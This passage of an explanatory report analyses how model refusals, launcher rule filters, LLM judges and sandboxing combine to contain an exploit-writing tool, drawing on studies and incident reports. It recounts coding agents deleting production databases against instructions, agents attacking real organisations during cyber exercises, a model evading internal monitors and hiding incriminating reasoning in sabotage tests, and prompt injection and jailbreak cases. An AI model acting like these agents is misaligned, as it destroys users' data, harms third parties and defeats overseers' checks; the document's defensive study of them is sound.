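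- GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions and looked like the best judge by far. With reviews counted as misses, its miss rate was 9.8%, about the same as Opus's.
- Its misses had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.25 with those of the other judges, which rose to at least 0.33.
- Adding it to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but eight of those were reviews.
- Pairing it with a Claude judge seemed clearly better than pairing two Claude judges, and about half of that advantage disappeared.
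- In direct comparisons on one of the collections, pairs with a rule layer beat pairs of judges by a statistically significant margin in six of 12 cases. With reviews counted as misses, they did so in all 12.

The stricter count is the right one for an exploit-writing tool that runs unattended overnight, unless its launcher holds doubtful scripts for someone to review in the morning. Even then, the reviewer is another layer with its own miss rate, which Yang's lenient count in effect sets to zero.

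### Why the result may not carry over to new code

The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions overall, but their miss rate varied widely between collections. They missed 8 of 129 in the collection Yang had tuned them on and 21 of 344 in a collection that had prompted new rules. In the third collection, which covers cloud accounts, databases, software packages and similar matters, they missed 46 of 87, the 52.9% reported earlier for unfamiliar actions. The judges did much better there, and none missed more than three of those 46. A generator might not make up for the launcher's gaps so reliably. If it writes 20% of the dangerous payloads it should refuse, and the launcher misses 52.9% of dangerous scripts, the joint miss rate is above 10% even if the two fail independently.

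Yang also ran the rules and three of the judges on shell snippets from another team's benchmark, RedCode. Of 558 risky snippets, the rules missed 431 (77%) and the judges each missed between 336 and 407 (60–73%). Pairs that included the rules fell only about midway between complete overlap and independence, though they still did better than pairs of judges. Most of the extra joint misses disappeared once Yang accounted for some snippets being harder than others for every layer. This is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, here affecting two quite different mechanisms. Independence would not have made these stacks effective, because layers that miss 77% and 60% of snippets would both miss 46% even if they failed independently.

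Adding rules didn't necessarily make the stack safer. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0% by catching 19 more dangerous actions. But all four judges had already caught 17 of these, and any three judges together had caught all 19, so the stack let through exactly the same actions as before. This is one set of rules on one group of test cases, and other additions could well do better. Still, the result suggests that builders will find more useful rules by studying the dangerous scripts that the generator did write. A rule that blocks reverse shells the generator already refuses to write will improve the launcher's test score without making the tool safer.

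Yang tested directly whether the rules and judges fail independently and could not confirm it, though the overall result may look like good evidence that they do. The test used the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one the rules caught. A value of 1 means independence, and Yang decided in advance to accept any value reliably between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. For the rules and Opus, for example, the 90% interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79. Three of the pairs had too little data to pass even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1.

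All four pairs did pass a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30. Yang discarded that test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though these two judges clearly tended to miss the same actions. Yang wrote, "Independence was not established."

Miss rates also changed when the models changed. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a separate run. The two runs also delivered the tasks differently, so the model may not explain the whole gap. The provider's service answered 50 of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, usually with no notice except a field in the log. The contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs remained despite these changes. A builder who repeats the measurement after each update, as Ghanem recommends, also needs to record which model answered.

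### When an attacker responds to the safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against attacks that adapted to each one, whereas nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the layers. The attacks tried to get two older small chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, to answer 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. The other five were two filters on the text of the prompt, two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity, and a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt.

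Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three different things:

- **The same goal.** An attacker can get the same harmful request past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each. For a generator and launcher, this would mean that someone can get the model to write a reverse shell, and that some reverse shell, perhaps a quite different one, passes the rules.
- **The same input.** Both safeguards miss one and the same prompt. The correlation formula describes this kind of failure, and it corresponds to a script that the generator writes and the launcher then accepts.
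- **The whole stack.** An attacker works against all the safeguards as they operate together. This is what a harmful user of a hosted tool would do.

These can give different answers. Two safeguards might each fall to a specially written prompt although no single prompt gets past both.

On Vicuna-7B, the correlations for the same goal were 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model. When the researchers repeated the same attack without safeguards, the successes of separate runs still had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answers to. The difficulty of the requests accounted for about 71% of the association between safeguards, and the rest was too small to attribute to any particular pair.

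Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1.000 in their failures on the same input because neither blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. A builder who computed only the correlation might conclude that they share some deep weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, which would show that neither safeguard was doing anything.

The test of the whole stack is the most relevant to a builder who plans to combine separately measured results. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of the attacks, while the best of the six let through 65% on its own. The predicted rate for the six together was 47%, based on counting only the requests on which every safeguard had failed individually. Stacking therefore lowered the rate by 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted 18.

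The stack also refused far more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60% were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when tested separately, but the full stack refused 83%. Some safeguards changed the input to the model or to later safeguards, and the combination produced refusals that no safeguard produced alone. Something similar could happen in an exploit-writing tool, because every change to the generator's instructions also changes the scripts that reach the launcher. This is a good reason to measure false alarms on the complete tool.

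The guard model provided nearly all of the protection, but its performance depended heavily on the type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a genetic search, which improves prompts over many generations by selection, and a language model that rewrites its own prompts. With no safeguards, the genetic search succeeded 74% of the time and the rewriting model 22%. The guard let through 3% of attempts by the genetic search and 19% by the rewriting model, although the rewriting model tried only about one-thirtieth as many prompts. The guard therefore stopped most of the genetic search's attacks but very few of the rewriting model's, though this comparison is rough because the attacks with and without the guard were separate searches. A builder who had tested only the genetic search would have estimated the miss rate at 3% and not known about the 19% rate for the rewriting model.

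These experiments tested single requests to chat models from 2023, without exploit code or a launcher, so the percentages won't transfer to a current tool. The results' dependence on the type of attack seems likely to transfer, because a rule layer that looks only for known text can at least as easily block one kind of attack and miss another.

### What gets through once the generator has complied

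Liu and colleagues ran a test closer to the launcher's task. They prompted Qwen3-Coder-30B with attack requests from RedCode and kept 600 shell commands that it wrote. They checked every command with CARE and the rival guards, and ran it in a sandbox to see whether it worked. With no guard, 449 of the 600 commands (74.83%) succeeded. With CARE's rules alone, 224 (37.33%) passed the check and succeeded.

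The 37.33% is a share of all 600 commands, including 151 that would have failed without any guard. Of the 449 that worked, the rules let through 224, or 50%. This is close to the figure a builder needs, the launcher's miss rate once the generator has complied, because every command CARE checked was one a model had written when asked for an attack.

The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous requests for which the generator writes the payload, multiplied by the launcher's miss rate on those scripts. This calculation doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently, because the launcher's miss rate covers only scripts the generator let through. Liu and colleagues don't report how often Qwen refused, so their test gives only the launcher's miss rate.

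This half of the evidence is also imperfect. The commands are general shell attacks, and few exploit generators produce only those. The sandbox blocked network connections beyond the local machine, so a reverse shell or a download from elsewhere could not have completed normally. The count of successful attacks is therefore least informative about those two of the three payload classes.

Liu and colleagues' results also allow a rough calculation of Ghanem's ratio $R$ across all 600 commands, including those that didn't work. The figures for published exploits can be calculated from the reported scores.

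| Launcher | Missed, model-written commands | Missed, main test of 220 dangerous commands | Missed, published exploit snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22-rule regex filter | 92% | 83% | 30% |
| CARE, rules only | 46% | 24% | 44% |

With the main test as the baseline, $R$ is about 1.9 for CARE's rules and 1.1 for the regex filter. With published exploits as the baseline, it is about 1.05 for CARE's rules and 3.1 for the regex filter. The two comparisons suggest opposite conclusions about which launcher shares the model's blind spots. Most of the difference probably comes from the kinds of attack in each collection, and who wrote the code may account for very little of it. $R$ is informative only if both sets of scripts attempt the same tasks.

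The table also shows that testing only on published exploits could badly mislead a builder. The regex filter was the better of the two on those exploits, but it stopped only 13 of the 449 model-written attacks that worked.

Adding an LLM judge to CARE's rules weakened the defence, raising the share of commands that passed and succeeded from 37.33% to 52.50%. The judge released 92 commands that the rules had stopped, and 91 of them worked. On the main test, it had released only three commands, all harmless.

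The judge was the same Qwen model that had written the commands, and Liu and colleagues suggest this as a plausible cause. The result fits the earlier warning about letting a model judge its own code, but it doesn't isolate that cause. Two guard models from other companies, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, each let through about 94% of the working attacks, so using a different developer's model didn't guarantee a better check. IBM's Granite Guardian let through only 35%, but it also blocked more than half of the harmless commands in three related tests. The experiment does support the earlier advice that no judge should be able to overrule the rules.

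Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, provide one of the few counts of joint failures that include a model's own refusals. They sent 720 harmful prompts to a small Qwen model, which answered 527. A separate filter, Jev, checked the same prompts and let 22 through. Both safeguards failed on 17 prompts, compared with the $22 \times 527/720$, or about 16, expected if they failed independently.

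This looks like near-perfect independence, but 22 prompts are too few to rule out a substantial correlation. The model also refused so rarely that a correlation would have been hard to detect. A hand check of 40 answers that the researchers had counted as failures found that six were safe. Jev checked the user's prompt, much as a provider's filter does, whereas a launcher checks the code.

In another configuration, Jev also checked some of the finished answers without seeing the question, which is closer to what a launcher sees. It reviewed 36 answers to harmful prompts and blocked seven. These cases were borderline by design, and some of the answers were probably harmless, so the other 29 are not all misses. Still, the prompt filter's coverage was nearly complete and this check's was much lower, so request checks and output checks need separate tests.

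### How to measure the pair directly

The missing experiment is fairly simple. A team that already runs an exploit-writing tool would prepare several hundred requests about known flaws in its own test copies of software. Some would ask directly for one of the three payload classes, as a harmful user might. The rest would be legitimate requests, some accompanied by a document with planted instructions and others with nothing unusual about them. The team should keep the results for the three groups separate, because an average would depend on how many requests of each kind it included.

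The generator would answer each request with its normal instructions, account and provider filters. Two people would then independently label each result as a refusal, an exploit with a harmless proof, or a script with a forbidden payload. The launcher would check every script with execution switched off. The joint miss rate is the number of scripts with a forbidden payload that pass the check, divided by the number of requests that could have led to such a script.

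With 600 direct requests, a joint miss rate of 5% would produce about 30 misses and a rate of 10% about 60, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Very low rates take more requests to measure. If no payload got through in 300 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. This makes ordinary requests the hardest to test, because a good generator will seldom add a reverse shell that the user didn't request.

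The joint miss rate alone would not explain why the layers fail together. When the generator refuses a request, there is no script for the launcher to check, so half of the comparison is missing. The team could fill the gap by having a security specialist write a stand-in script for every request, again for checking only. This would allow two comparisons:

- Among the stand-in scripts, does the launcher miss more of those for requests that the generator accepted than for requests it refused? If so, the same tasks are hard for both layers.
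- For the requests that the generator accepted, does the launcher miss more of the generator's scripts than of the specialist's? If so, something about the model's way of writing code gets past the rules.

A shared weakness on certain tasks needs rules aimed at those tasks, while a problem with the model's style needs rules that depend less on exact wording, such as CARE's checks on what a command does and where it acts. Writing several hundred stand-in scripts would take a lot of work, and a smaller sample of requests would probably be enough for a first look.

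The team should run each request several times, because refusals vary between attempts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama-2, a third run overturned a clear conclusion supported by the first two. The team should also log which model version answered each time, and list scripts sent to a person separately so that readers can count them as blocked or not. Running a matching set of harmless requests would give the combined false-alarm rate, including deletions like the one in the lunary test.

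Even a careful test with fixed requests would cover only mistakes and attacks similar to those it included. To learn how well the two layers together resist an adaptive attacker, the team would have to let authorised testers who know about both layers attack the complete tool, then report the testers' success for each type of attack.

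## How have these safeguards fared in real use?

There appears to be no published incident in which both safeguards failed in an exploit-writing tool, with the model failing to refuse a payload and the launcher then failing to stop it. The closest incidents from 2025 and 2026 involve coding agents that deleted live databases, agents that attacked real targets during security tests, and criminals who used commercial models to write attack code. In most of these, a single safeguard failed, and in the database deletions that safeguard was little more than an instruction.

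### When the model errs

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, from Lemkin's social media posts, that the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented changes to production systems. The agent could evidently still change the database, so the freeze protected the database only as long as the model complied.

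Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar deletion on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent ran into mismatched login details in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It then used an access token with very broad permissions to send one request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The request deleted the production database and all of its volume-level backups in under ten seconds.

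Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But nothing limited the damage once the model ignored this rule. The token allowed far more than the task required, and, according to Tom's Hardware, Railway's system wiped the backups along with the database.

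A launcher that blocks by pattern might not have helped PocketOS. A rule against file-deletion commands would not have matched, because the agent's command only sent a network request and the deletion happened at Railway. CARE lets a plain network download run, and it might give a similar score to a deletion request sent with the same program. A rule against Railway's deletion requests would have worked only if somebody had thought to write it. CVEHunt's restriction on destinations doesn't require anyone to anticipate the specific request, since it rejects any code that would contact another machine.

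Both agents later produced text admitting fault, which featured heavily in the press coverage. A model generates such an admission when asked for an explanation, so the admission is weak evidence of why the model sent the command. The broad token and the vulnerable backups explain the scale of the damage much better.

Neither agent was writing exploits. A closer case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 2026, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. During this exercise, agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The exercise had 122 runs in total, but that figure doesn't show how many went wrong. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which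 targets others through software or services they rely on.

The basic problem was the choice of target, as in the three incidents Anthropic disclosed. Even an exploit with a harmless payload is an intrusion if it runs against a stranger's server.

It is also unclear whether newer models make this mistake less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right, because the tasks differ. AISI's is probably more relevant to an exploit-writing tool, since a model that behaves well on ordinary programming may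 behave differently when its job is to break into systems.

### When someone misleads the model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the clearest real case of a misled model. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted instructions in the automated evaluation sandbox of an AI services vendor. The sandbox then exposed the credentials it held, including the vendor's production keys for several AI providers. The group then used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to gain that access failed.

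An exploit-writing tool has a fairly similar setup, because it also processes strangers' material automatically inside an isolated environment. A launcher that blocks only the three payload classes (reverse shells, download-and-execute and destructive commands) would not have stopped the theft, because stealing a key only requires reading it and sending it somewhere. The sandbox didn't prevent the theft either, because the key was already inside it.

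Coding agents' text filters also have weaknesses, such as the mismatch between Claude Code's read-only check and the shell. Vendors have mostly responded by fixing particular flaws and adding monitoring.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses and acts on a user's behalf. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, let an outsider control the agent remotely for the length of a session and impersonate its user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the model and succeeded in about half of its attempts. OpenAI deployed fixes for the reported flaws within one business day. That is impressively quick, but it is little evidence of how many other flaws remain.

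The monitoring is newer and began with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the deployed model uses tools, which it says takes significant compute. For a tool built on Astra, this adds a check outside both the generator and the launcher that the builder doesn't have to maintain. OpenAI also reports that Astra resists planted instructions much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which weakens this check because the monitors read that reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The tests were deliberately hostile, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. But planted text can also contain hostile instructions, so builders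 can't rely on the monitor to notice everything the model is misled into doing.

### When the user is the attacker

When someone runs generated code on their own machine, the only safeguards left are the model's refusals and the provider's monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of users they caught, which give some idea of what each safeguard achieved.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that were probably linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The users wanted help with malware, including programs to steal passwords and control other people's computers. The model refused direct requests for exploits and keyloggers, but it did produce smaller pieces of code, which OpenAI considers not inherently malicious. The users then probably assembled these pieces into working malware.

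The refusals blocked the obviously malicious requests but did not stop the project as a whole. Yang described much the same difficulty with rules, where identical text can serve an engineer or a thief. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the group abilities it couldn't have got from public sources. But OpenAI could not verify what the group did outside ChatGPT, so the harm that followed is unknown.

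OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups partly because the users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for those groups. It concluded that one Russian-language operator was managing several accounts, disabled them all, and shared technical indicators with other companies. More careful criminals would not have posted the evidence on Telegram, and it's hard to know how much the investigation depended on those posts.

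In its wider report of the same month, OpenAI (2025) saw no evidence of new tactics or novel offensive capabilities from its models. The cases Anthropic published eleven months later are much more serious. In most of them, the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had Claude agents look for flaws in the software of network appliances, write exploits, test them on laboratory copies of the appliances and revise them until they worked. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations and also tried to exploit the same kinds of appliance at government bodies around the world.

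Until the group used the exploits, its process was nearly the same as that of a defender's tool, so a provider's filter that checks one request at a time would have little basis for distinguishing them. The group differed in its other activities, such as reconnaissance of foreign governments, and in what it did with the finished exploits. A provider can see some of this by looking across a customer's sessions, which is a reason to monitor accounts as well as refuse requests.

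In another of Anthropic's cases, an espionage operator that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware, and modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. This is the retry problem from the previous sections in a real attack, with commercial security products in place of the launcher. Anthropic warns that attackers may now get past such detections faster than defenders can write new ones. A launcher's rules are safer from this if outsiders can't query them repeatedly, which is easier to arrange for a private tool than for a product anyone can buy.

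### Catching the account

Anthropic also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common use was offensive tooling, which includes writing malware, at 67.3% of the accounts (about 560). Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users.

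A ban comes after some misuse, and sometimes after a lot. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used Claude to help develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked.

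This campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys (the credentials that let a program use a paid model) stolen from other customers. Stolen keys make monitoring harder because the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner, and they weaken identity checks because the provider has verified that owner rather than the attacker. In a separate case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks.

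Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none on Fable or Mythos. It notes that the safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well explain the difference, but attackers may also have had less access to Fable and Mythos, or avoided detection when using them. The absence of known cases is consistent with all three explanations.

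### What government tests found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) presents results from two years of government testing. AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. Jailbroken models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The time an expert needed to get past safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Those figures are for biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily, and AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to protect without blocking useful work. Exploit code has many legitimate uses, so by that reasoning it should be among the harder subjects to protect.

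AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Resistance depended mainly on how much effort the developer had put into it. The report covers models released up to October 2025. OpenAI has since reported a large improvement on its own cyber jailbreak tests, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

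The miss rate on that set therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. At 8.5%, someone making five independent attempts would still have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI uses classifiers and account monitoring in addition to the model's refusals, so this isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed. But it shows why monitoring repeated attempts matters even when a model refuses most of them.

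### What the refusals now hold back

A failed refusal matters more when the model is more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a test in which AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

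GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company could therefore be harder to break into, but a few hundred dollars is still a very low price for this kind of attack.

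The test was run with the safeguards off, so it shows what a user might get when they fail, but not how often they work. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more of OpenAI's jailbreak requests than the older Sol did. But Sol couldn't solve Zero Energy, so each harmful request that Astra fails to refuse could help an attacker much more. Nobody has published the numbers needed to tell whether the overall risk from harmful users went up or down.

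### Downloadable models

These protections don't necessarily apply to models that people download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, and that users can often reverse refusal training easily.

AISI's tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but its refusals were so inconsistent that they barely affected the testing.

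The remaining protection is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are less capable than closed ones. AISI compared the two on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tested, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

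If a gap of four to seven months also held for the newest models, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would be available to download between about January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps, and a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that a later model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed US models. The extrapolation could easily be wrong by many months. But refusals by commercial models can delay a determined attacker only for roughly as long as the gap lasts, and defenders have to use that time to find and patch their own flaws.

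### Why incidents don't give a success rate

To calculate how often a safeguard works, we need to know how often it stopped something and how often it failed. Companies rarely publish the first number. A deletion that a launcher blocks is recorded in a private log, while a deleted customer database makes the news. The Replit and PocketOS cases became public because the people affected wrote about them, so we can't use them to estimate how often coding agents delete databases or how often a written rule prevents it.

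The laboratories' reports have a similar gap. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found and says they aren't typical. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes the company as saying that the 832 accounts are also "just a subset" of those it banned, chosen because it had enough detail to analyse them. Even a complete count of bans wouldn't be enough to calculate the miss rate. If 832 were the full count, monitoring would have caught 83% of the accounts misusing the model if there were 1,000 of them, but less than 1% if there were 100,000.

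Providers could narrow this gap without revealing how their safeguards work by publishing the number of cyber requests they refuse, the number of accounts they ban, and the typical time between an account's first harmful request and its ban. These figures would omit harmful accounts that nobody detects, so outsiders would have to estimate those through deliberate tests. A builder who runs an exploit-writing tool can estimate misses more directly, because the launcher can record every script it receives, including the ones it allows. The builder could check a random sample of the allowed scripts by hand to estimate how many dangerous ones are getting through.

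## What limits the damage when both layers miss?

Refusal and pattern blocking both depend on recognising dangerous code, but containment limits what any running code can reach. If the generator writes a reverse shell and the launcher's rules don't match it, the shell still can't connect out from a machine with no outside connection.

Containment is therefore likely to fail at different times from the other two layers, mainly when it is misconfigured or the isolating software has flaws. It does not stop a harmful user from copying the code and running it elsewhere.

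Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included stealing the employee's cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts with the same instructions. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of reach.

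### Setting up the test machine

The launcher starts a new virtual machine for each run and deletes it afterwards. A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, so an exploit that crashes or takes over that kernel has not yet reached the host. Any host folder the virtual machine can write to is a gap in this protection. Anthropic's Cowork can share folders as read-only, or let Claude write files but not delete them. Read-only is safer for exploit code, because overwriting a file can do as much damage as deleting it.

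The virtual machine should have no outbound network access by the time generated code runs. A pipeline like CVE-Genie has to download the vulnerable software first, so the builder can let it install everything and then disconnect the machine. The generator can call its provider from outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved the program that calls the model out of Cowork's virtual machine for reliability and left code execution inside. The launcher should also test for an outbound connection before every run and cancel the run if it finds one, because the Claude models that attacked three real organisations did so during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access.

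No real credentials should enter the virtual machine. The AI services vendor that lost its production keys had left them inside its sandbox. Cowork keeps the user's credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a limited session token, which Anthropic can revoke separately. An exploit test usually needs only made-up accounts on the test copy.

The exploit still has to reach its target, so the builder lists the permitted addresses and blocks the rest. The block has to sit outside the virtual machine, because an exploit that gains full control of the machine can change its settings.

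Finally, the launcher shuts the machine down after a short time, which ends any open connections and background processes. The sqlparse run took five minutes, so a 15-minute limit would have been generous. A time limit can't replace the other measures, though, since PocketOS lost its database in under ten seconds.

### What each payload could still do

| Payload | What defeats it | What remains possible |
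|---|---|---|
| Download-and-execute | No outbound network | Running harmful code that the exploit already contains, or fetching some from another machine on the test network |
| Reverse shell | No outbound network and a list of permitted targets | Giving control to someone who already has access to the test network |
| Destructive command | A disposable virtual machine with no real credentials and no writable host folders | Destroying everything inside the machine, including any test results stored there |

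If an exploit wipes the test log that would have recorded its success, the tool may report that the patch worked. The launcher should copy results out as they appear and mark a test as inconclusive if its log is missing.

### Forbidden actions or permitted ones?

An omission from a list of forbidden actions lets a harmful action through, whereas an omission from a list of permitted actions blocks a legitimate one. Which list to use depends mostly on whether the builder can write down everything legitimate. That is close to impossible for the commands and functions an exploit might use, but easy for the machines it needs to contact, because there is often only one. A sensible design therefore uses a forbidden list for the script's text and a permitted list for its network connections.

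In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) measured the drawbacks of permitted lists for ordinary agents. An agent usually holds credentials that work for a whole session, but AGENTCAP makes it obtain a new signed token for every use of a tool. The token names the action, the resource and the declared purpose, and limits how long and how often the agent can use it. In the banking example, a token to send money covers one payment within 30 seconds, and only after the agent has checked the balance. The payee must also come from a trusted source such as the user's request, so AGENTCAP rejects a payee who appears only in a document the agent read.

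Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested this on two benchmarks of planted instructions, AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | Change in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −3.9 points |
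| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −2.0 points |

Progent, a stricter system than AGENTCAP, stopped about as many attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but the agent completed only 68% of harmless tasks, compared with 78% under AGENTCAP and about 81% with neither system. Progent often allowed only values predicted from the task, so it blocked legitimate calls that used other values. A model generated Progent's rules during each run, whereas Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao prepared AGENTCAP's in advance, which may explain part of the difference. They ran each test once and did not try adaptive attackers.

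AGENTCAP also limits retries. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score whenever it is denied a request. By default, the agent loses permission to change anything after the second denial, and AGENTCAP isolates it after the third. If a launcher has an independent 25% chance of missing each dangerous version, stopping after two attempts instead of five would cut the chance that at least one gets through from 76% to 44%.

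In an exploit-writing tool, this kind of permission is best applied to the launcher. One token could allow one script to run once against one named test copy. The token couldn't control what the script does once it starts, because the whole run is a single tool call.

### Rules in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules in the Linux kernel, which every program has to use to start another program, open a file or connect to a network. Before the agent starts, a trusted process loads rules that the agent can't remove. When a program does something that matches a rule, ActPlane can block the operation, end the program or just send a warning.

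ActPlane also tracks where information goes. If a program reads a file of passwords, ActPlane labels the program, and the label spreads to every program it starts and every file it writes. A rule can then stop any program with that label from connecting to the network. A builder could probably use these labels against download-and-execute too, by labelling whatever comes from the network and refusing to start it as a program, but Zheng and colleagues did not test such a rule.

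The ActPlane paper compares ActPlane with an LLM filter, text patterns and a system that tracks information only through the agent's tool calls, using 190 recorded sequences of agent actions. Of these, 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the alternatives detected 34–40%. Nearly all of the advantage came from violations inside a script or another program, which is where an exploit runs. ActPlane also mishandled 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, compared with 28 for the text patterns.

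On a separate benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane cut the number with unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it. It slowed recorded agent work by 1.9% and a heavier workload by at most 8.4%.

A model wrote the rules in these tests, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false alarms on the recorded sequences. ActPlane checks behaviour instead of text, but it still relies on a list of forbidden actions. A rule that names one program won't match another program that does the same job, and ActPlane can't monitor what happens inside a remote service. It also depends on an intact kernel, so it can't be the main protection when the exploit under test attacks the kernel.

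Agents complied after 97.7% of detections when they were told why ActPlane had stopped them, compared with 31.4% when they received only a generic error. As in any retry loop, this feedback would also help a misled generator, so a builder should withhold it for the three payload classes.

### A test with the refusals removed

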